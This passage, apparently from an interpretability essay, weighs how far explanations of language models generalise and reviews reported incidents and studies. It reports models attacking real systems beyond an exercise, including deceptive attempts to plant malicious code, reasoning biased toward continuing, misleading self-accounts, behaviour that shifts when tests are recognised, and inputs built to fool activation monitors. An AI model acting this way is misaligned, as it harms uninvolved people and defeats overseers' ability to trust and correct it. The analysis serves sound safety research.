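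If one kind of data can't identify a quantity, collecting more of it won't help. A researcher could record a model's activations on a million prompts and know a probe's accuracy almost exactly without knowing what changing those activations would do. Similarly, the thousands of explanations that fitted the small XOR network form an equivalence class under the tests they all passed, so repeating those tests would not rule any of them out.

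### Rerunning the network

Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims about a model's output remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision, which seems to mean data in which someone has deliberately varied the concept of interest. Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved background factors from what happened.
2. Change the variable of interest.
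3. Work out the result with the background factors held fixed.

A doctor usually can't complete the first step, but a researcher studying a neural network has almost nothing to infer. Asiaee describes a network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside factor is the input, so the prompt and the intervention determine every later activation and the output. If the model's words are sampled at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers.

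In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out what it would have answered if layer 5 had held its activations from "The Colosseum is in", a researcher with the weights can overwrite layer 5, run the remaining layers and read the answer. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone cannot settle this question, because it lacks a structural model of how hidden factors behave. But the network's own program is a structural model, and it has no hidden factors. The researcher can also search for a change that turns a jailbroken response into a refusal, and check it by running the prompt again.

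Researchers can test counterfactuals about specified activations, so it is wrong to call these "largely unverifiable." Joshi and colleagues are still right that a researcher must say what she holds fixed, for instance whether backup heads can respond when she ablates a head, but she can run the experiment both ways.

### Counterfactuals about concepts

"Would the model have admitted its mistake if it had been more honest?" is a harder question, because it doesn't specify any activations. A researcher first has to decide which change would make the model more honest. She might subtract the average activations on dishonest answers from the average on honest ones.

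Joshi and colleagues point out that a vector's label depends on the examples used to derive it. If all the honest answers were formal and all the dishonest ones chatty, the vector could equally well be labelled "honesty" or "formality". Suppose a researcher adds the vector, reruns the prompt, and the model admits its mistake. She has verified what the vector does on that prompt, but not that greater honesty would have had the same effect. Repeating the run cannot help. She needs examples that are honest but chatty, or dishonest but formal, and even these rule out only formality, not other rival labels. Joshi and colleagues' claim is sound for counterfactuals about concepts.

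### Steering directions

Even a verified counterfactual covers only one prompt. Causal researchers use the term transportability for the question of when an effect measured in one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues think interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted the tools for answering it, but researchers have now made many measurements of what carries over to new settings.

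Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it generates text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 findings by Tan and colleagues that steering often works poorly on unfamiliar or slightly reworded prompts. Even on familiar prompts, some responses did not change or changed in the wrong direction.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, distinguished between whether a vector works at all in a given setting and whether a vector from one setting works in another. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow these hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and the vector was meant to make them mention the hint.

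In Gemma-3 12B, the largest model, the share of responses that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but by 10 on the reasoning problems of BBH and 6 on the advanced science questions of GPQA. In Gemma-3 4B, the change was close to zero on all three. Vectors made with a different hint or dataset worked about as well in the 12B model as those made for the setting being tested.

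On MMLU, the share of hint-following answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the hinted answer about as often as before, so the vector probably didn't work by drawing more attention to the hint. But a response can mention a hint that didn't affect its answer. The experiment therefore shows that the vector makes the model mention hints more often, but not whether it makes the model's account of its own reasoning more accurate.

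### Probes

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a deceptive response above an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

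The information was therefore present, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't generalize to the new datasets. Yoo and Skapars divided the activations into 100 directions and used labelled examples from each new dataset to select 8 to 15 of them. A probe trained only on role-play but restricted to these directions scored 0.929 on one of the insider trading datasets and 0.832 on sandbagging. When a language model chose the directions by reading descriptions of them, without any of the new data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the role-play data left a large equivalence class of directions that detect deception equally well on role-play, but only some of them work on other datasets.

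Probes trained on more varied data do better on new inputs. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports an experiment in which each probe was trained on 28 of 29 datasets and tested on the remaining one. The best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on data like its training data.

Success on new data can also mislead, because a transfer test can rule out only the shortcuts that fail on that data. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie-detection probe that scored a perfect 1.000 whichever of three subjects (geography, science or history) it was trained on and whichever other it was tested on. But the lies shared a template, and the paper says the probe may have learned to recognise that.

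### Circuits

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of four common tasks, for example by using three names instead of two. They found a circuit for each version in up to three models, then tested whether each circuit worked on another version as well as that version's own circuit did. The table counts the pairs of versions.

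| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which item is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were large. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for prompts that ask about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

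Mixing different prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues ran one search on a mixture of addition and box problems. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuits found for each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task. A researcher who saw only the first two numbers might conclude that the model solves both tasks in the same way.

The results for repeated sequences agree with those of Makou and colleagues, whose copying circuits worked across common and rare words despite having different connections. They found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. Some differences between circuits come from the search itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that when researchers repeated the search on resampled data, two circuits for the same task shared on average only 56% of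 the connections that appeared in either.

An explanation can also fail to transfer because the model processes the new inputs differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of up to eight digits. He measured the importance of each connection separately for every combination of lengths, and the combinations fell into about five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The model doesn't seem to treat addition as commutative, so a circuit that explains only one order may still be correct for that order.

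### Judging methods by what they achieve

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by judging methods on their results rather than on whether they explain the network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes giving up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks, which still seems far out of reach. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, which can be measured on current models and should indicate progress towards the goal. It then tries the simplest methods first, including ordinary prompting.

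For much of 2024, the team measured how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how useful the improvement was. It learned more from a proxy task, which tested its prediction that probes based on interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. They mostly did not.

The pragmatic position's main success comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something important without a full account of how the model recognises tests. The pragmatic position still leaves room for explanations, since a proxy task can be to test a prediction that follows from one.

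Research on circuits gives some support for measuring performance directly. In one setting in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, when faithfulness scores favoured the worse of two circuits, choosing a circuit by those scores lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations of the success that would hold for the proxy but fail for the goal. This is an identifiability requirement, and meeting it takes causal assumptions about what stays the same between the proxy and the goal. They think the autoencoder probes failed because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. The Sonnet result also depends on such an assumption. The 8% figure indicates how the model would behave outside a test only if the vector removes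 the model's awareness of being tested and changes nothing else that affects its behaviour.

This reply seems logically right, but it doesn't yet help researchers much in practice. Joshi and colleagues can explain past failures, but they leave open whether their criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. They also concede that broad testing partly addresses the problem. The DeepMind team recommends such testing and warns that a lie detector that only catches statements like "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A test set in which liars never say this would expose the flaw, whichever side proposed it.

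Nobody can build such a test set for models that don't exist yet. The DeepMind team expects future models to differ qualitatively from current ones, and says researchers can therefore rarely study their real goal directly. Applying today's results to those models requires assuming which parts of the mechanism will stay the same.

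## What alignment tasks require of an explanation

How far an explanation has to carry over to new cases depends on what the explanation is for. An investigator may want to know why a model misbehaved on one occasion, and an engineer how to change the behaviour. A company that deploys the model needs to predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tried. The company may also claim that the model has no hidden tendency to do harm in circumstances that testing did not cover. These tasks correspond only roughly to the three kinds of explanation, with contrastive explanation suited to the incident, interventionist explanation to the change, and mechanistic explanation to the prediction and the claim of absence.

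### An incident and its replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise and tried, partly by deception, to get malicious code into a real person's software project. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The model had referred to the people involved as "personas", so one explanation was that it attacked rather than stopped because it took them for part of the simulation.

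Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the scenario. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and applied up to 16 edits, which stated or suggested that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the target.

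After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The replay counts against the hypothesis that the model attacked because it lacked evidence that the target was real. If that were the cause, supplying the evidence should have stopped the attack. The result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis that the model attacked because it falsely believed the target was simulated, since in some runs it still reasoned that way, whatever the summary said. The model's answers to direct questions may not reflect the judgement that guided its actions.

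The instruction not to attack made a difference, so "nothing told it not to" is a correct contrastive explanation of why the model attacked in the first set of runs but rarely in the second. Järviniemi and colleagues added the instruction on top of the 16 edits, so we don't know whether it would have been enough on its own. The explanation also doesn't cover why the model needed to be told not to attack.

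### Similar conduct, different causes

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models working on similar exercises reached real systems because of a misconfiguration. In July, the company had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now considers that claim too strong, because the claim relied on what the models said they believed. The table compares AISI's replays with Anthropic's.

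| Model and replay | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, AISI | 16 edits indicating that the target was real | It continued in every run |
| Mythos 5, AISI | The same edits and an instruction not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Strong hints that the system was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | A flat statement that the system was real | It gave up its original plan in every run |
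| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked significantly less often |
| Internal research model, Anthropic | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the situation was real | It stopped in every run, compared with 5.5% before |

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its conduct depended on evidence about authorisation, while the internal research model's conduct depended on whether it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. So "why did it attack rather than stop?" has different answers for models that behaved similarly.

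The two sets of Mythos 5 replays gave similar results for hints. At one point in Anthropic's replay, the model said the system might be real in about 11% of runs without hints and 88% with them, but it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time either way. The results for explicit statements seem to differ. One possible reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the last thing the model read, whereas AISI made its edits within a long summary. The incidents also differed, so this is only a guess.

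Sometimes a single run has no satisfying contrastive explanation. The internal research model stopped of its own accord after it came across the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, and never when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. The name therefore made stopping possible, but it does not explain why the model stopped in the original run and carried on in most replays with the same name. That difference may be due to chance in how the model's words were sampled.

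### What internal evidence adds

Both organisations suspect that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue with its task. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from its incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning in only 1% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about AISI's target, all of which concluded that it was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

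At least two processes could have led the model from its evidence to its action. The task may have distorted the model's judgement about whether the target is real, or the model may have judged correctly without that judgement affecting what it did next. The replays alone can't easily distinguish these processes, so an incident investigation that began with a contrastive question leads to a mechanistic one.

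Anthropic therefore examined the model's activations with two tools. The first, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a paragraph of text. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation 234 times. In 44 of those cases, the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real, although the model's own written words expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable sentences.

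Anthropic describes these results as weakly suggestive, partly because the autoencoder can produce false statements. Even a reliable reading would show only that the information was present, as with a probe. To find out whether a hidden doubt influenced the attack, researchers would need to strengthen or remove it and see whether the model's actions changed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. This time AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as part of its usual practice. In September, Anthropic had found no attempts to conceal evidence, but it called the conduct in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty". The record of what a model did to other people can support that judgement, but it cannot settle whether the model's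 reasoning matched its internal state.

### Changing a behaviour

An engineer who wants to change a behaviour needs an interventionist explanation, which describes what will happen if she alters something. Nguyen and colleagues made a model mention hints more often by adding a vector to its activations, without needing to know how the model decides what to mention. A change can even work through a pathway that is normally dormant, as Makelov and colleagues pointed out about fact editing.

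The engineer needs a foil, because stopping one behaviour is different from producing the right one. Anthropic's flat statement that the system was real ended the original plan, but in 22% of runs Mythos 5 searched for a simulated way to carry it out. The statement worked if the aim was to protect the real system, but only partly if the aim was to make the model give up the approach.

An engineer also needs to know how invariant the effect is. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it read the reminder immediately before acting, 55% of the time with one turn in between, and 40% with three. It never stopped without the reminder. An engineer who had tested only the first case would have greatly overestimated the safeguard.

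An explanation must also show how a change worked if the change can improve a test score without improving the behaviour. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that new training environments have reduced biased reasoning. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising tests.

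Here the intervention is the new training, X is the model's willingness to attack outsiders, and Y is the attack rate in tests. If training also makes the model better at recognising tests, it affects Y by a route that bypasses X. This violates Woodward's third condition, as a placebo effect does in a drug trial. A researcher could try to block the route by suppressing the model's recognition of tests, as in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the suppression must change nothing else that matters.

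### Predicting conduct in new conditions

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misconduct as severe as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both reality and simulation. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of runs. The two evaluations counted different actions, but the gap shows that extrapolating a rate from one set of scenarios to another is risky.

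An explanation can improve the prediction without describing any internal parts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a delivery rate of 0% in AISI's scenarios. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If these were the real reasons, GPT-5.5 should attack more often when the obstacles are smaller, and Opus 5.5 should not. Researchers can test this by removing the obstacles in a simulation. The explanation answers a what-if question, so it meets Woodward's requirement without describing attention heads or neurons.

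Knowing the mechanism matters more when nobody can create the new conditions in advance. The ideal gas law predicts pressure accurately until the gas becomes very dense. A molecular account explains that the law then fails because it ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them. Similarly, a good mechanistic explanation of a model's restraint would help us predict which changes would end it. Current circuits rarely support such predictions, since many of those that Rai and colleagues tested did not transfer even to another version of the same task.

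Prediction does not always require a mechanism. An invariant generalisation is enough if researchers can test the new conditions. Otherwise, they need a reason to expect the generalisation to hold, which a mechanism is well suited to provide.

### Showing that a disposition is absent

One bad run is enough to show that a model has a harmful disposition, but to show that it has none, we need to know about every input. Suppose that the model misbehaves on a share p of inputs. The chance that it behaves well in n independent tests is

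(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehavior is below about 0.1%. A model that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Random testing won't find a rare trigger either, since a sequence of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible values. No feasible set of tests would come close to covering every input, although a maximum input length makes the number finite, and testing them all would in principle settle the matter. Interventions on activations have the same limitation. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely inactive backup head can look exactly like a head that does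 nothing, so a researcher has to find the condition that activates it.

If we knew a network's complete mechanism, we could prove what it outputs for every input. The small network that Makelov and colleagues described sets h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so it must output x for every number x. If we knew only its outputs for a million inputs, we could not rule out that h₂ is nonzero for some other input.

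A language model's weights describe it completely, but nobody can use them to rule out harmful outputs. To do that, researchers would need a description that is short enough to reason about and still covers every route to a harmful output. Circuits are short because they leave out most of the network, and a hidden disposition could be in the part they omit. Researchers would also have to specify what kind of internal process counts as harmful.

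Companies argue for absence in other ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four supporting arguments:

- experience with the company's earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training that the models received
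- an alignment assessment of the models themselves

The first three mostly concern how a disposition might have arisen, so they are closer to what Siegel and Craver call etiological explanation than to constitutive explanation. The report lists as limitations that the model may have hidden capabilities, may be more aware of tests than the company thinks, and may show misalignment only in certain contexts.

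Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the report's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were too limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and based on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

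An argument from limited capabilities is that a model couldn't do catastrophic harm even if it had a harmful disposition. This argument gets weaker as models improve. A mechanistic explanation would support the stronger claim that the disposition is absent, so pairing the two is correct in principle. But METR's qualified agreement did not depend on a mechanistic explanation, and nobody has a complete one for a model of this size.

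### Are causal parts the right thing to look for?

Some critics doubt that safety research should try to break models down into causal parts at all. They argue that a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal states, so an explanation that identifies some of them will miss others. Their examples include the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found and a 2024 study in which Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. Bailey's team optimised inputs that made the model produce such output while its activations looked harmless. The inputs worked more than 90% of the time, and the monitors detected almost none of them. The team then kept retraining a monitor on all earlier attacks, and new attacks defeated it more than 70 times.

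One reply is that these attackers deliberately optimised against the monitors, so the study doesn't show that models disguise their activations in ordinary use. Another is that the monitors were mostly probes and similar detectors, which pick up activations that correlate with harmful output but may not cause it. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence against decoding than against causal analysis. Causal abstraction also allows many internal states to count as one value of a variable, but researchers still have to find a variable that covers all the relevant states.

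The criticism is serious for someone who claims that a model lacks a disposition, because they have to exclude every internal state that could produce it. It is less serious for an investigator, who only needs to identify the process that operated during the incident, or for an engineer, who only needs an intervention that works on the cases she cares about.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard behavioural methods are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss.

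### Training models to explain themselves

A model's own account of its conduct would be an easier source of explanations if people could trust it. Mythos 5's account was unreliable. In Anthropic's follow-up questions, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to give better accounts by comparing their answers with experimental results.

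One task uses activation patching. The model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the output changes and, if so, what it becomes. They then train a copy of the model, the explainer, to predict these results from a description of the patch and the inserted activation. The original model stays fixed, so anyone can check the explainer's answer by running the patch.

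Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe which inputs activate a given feature. A copy of Llama-3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 when it described features of the original, compared with 40 for an untrained method. Llama-3.1 70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two models. They attribute part of this advantage to a model's privileged access to its own internals, and found signs of it in the patching task too. However, the older Llama-3 8B did about as well as the copy, so having similar activations may matter more than being the same model.

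A successful explainer answers many what-if questions, so it comes close to meeting Woodward's requirements for an explanation, but it doesn't explain how the model's parts work together. It also has the weaknesses of the experiments used to train it. If a patch works through a dormant pathway, or a backup component hides the patch's effect, the explainer learns to predict that result rather than how the model normally works. When investigating an incident, researchers could use the explainer to choose which internal changes to test first. It is less useful for showing that a model lacks a disposition, because researchers can't train it on examples of a disposition they haven't found, and a reassuring answer would be hard to check.
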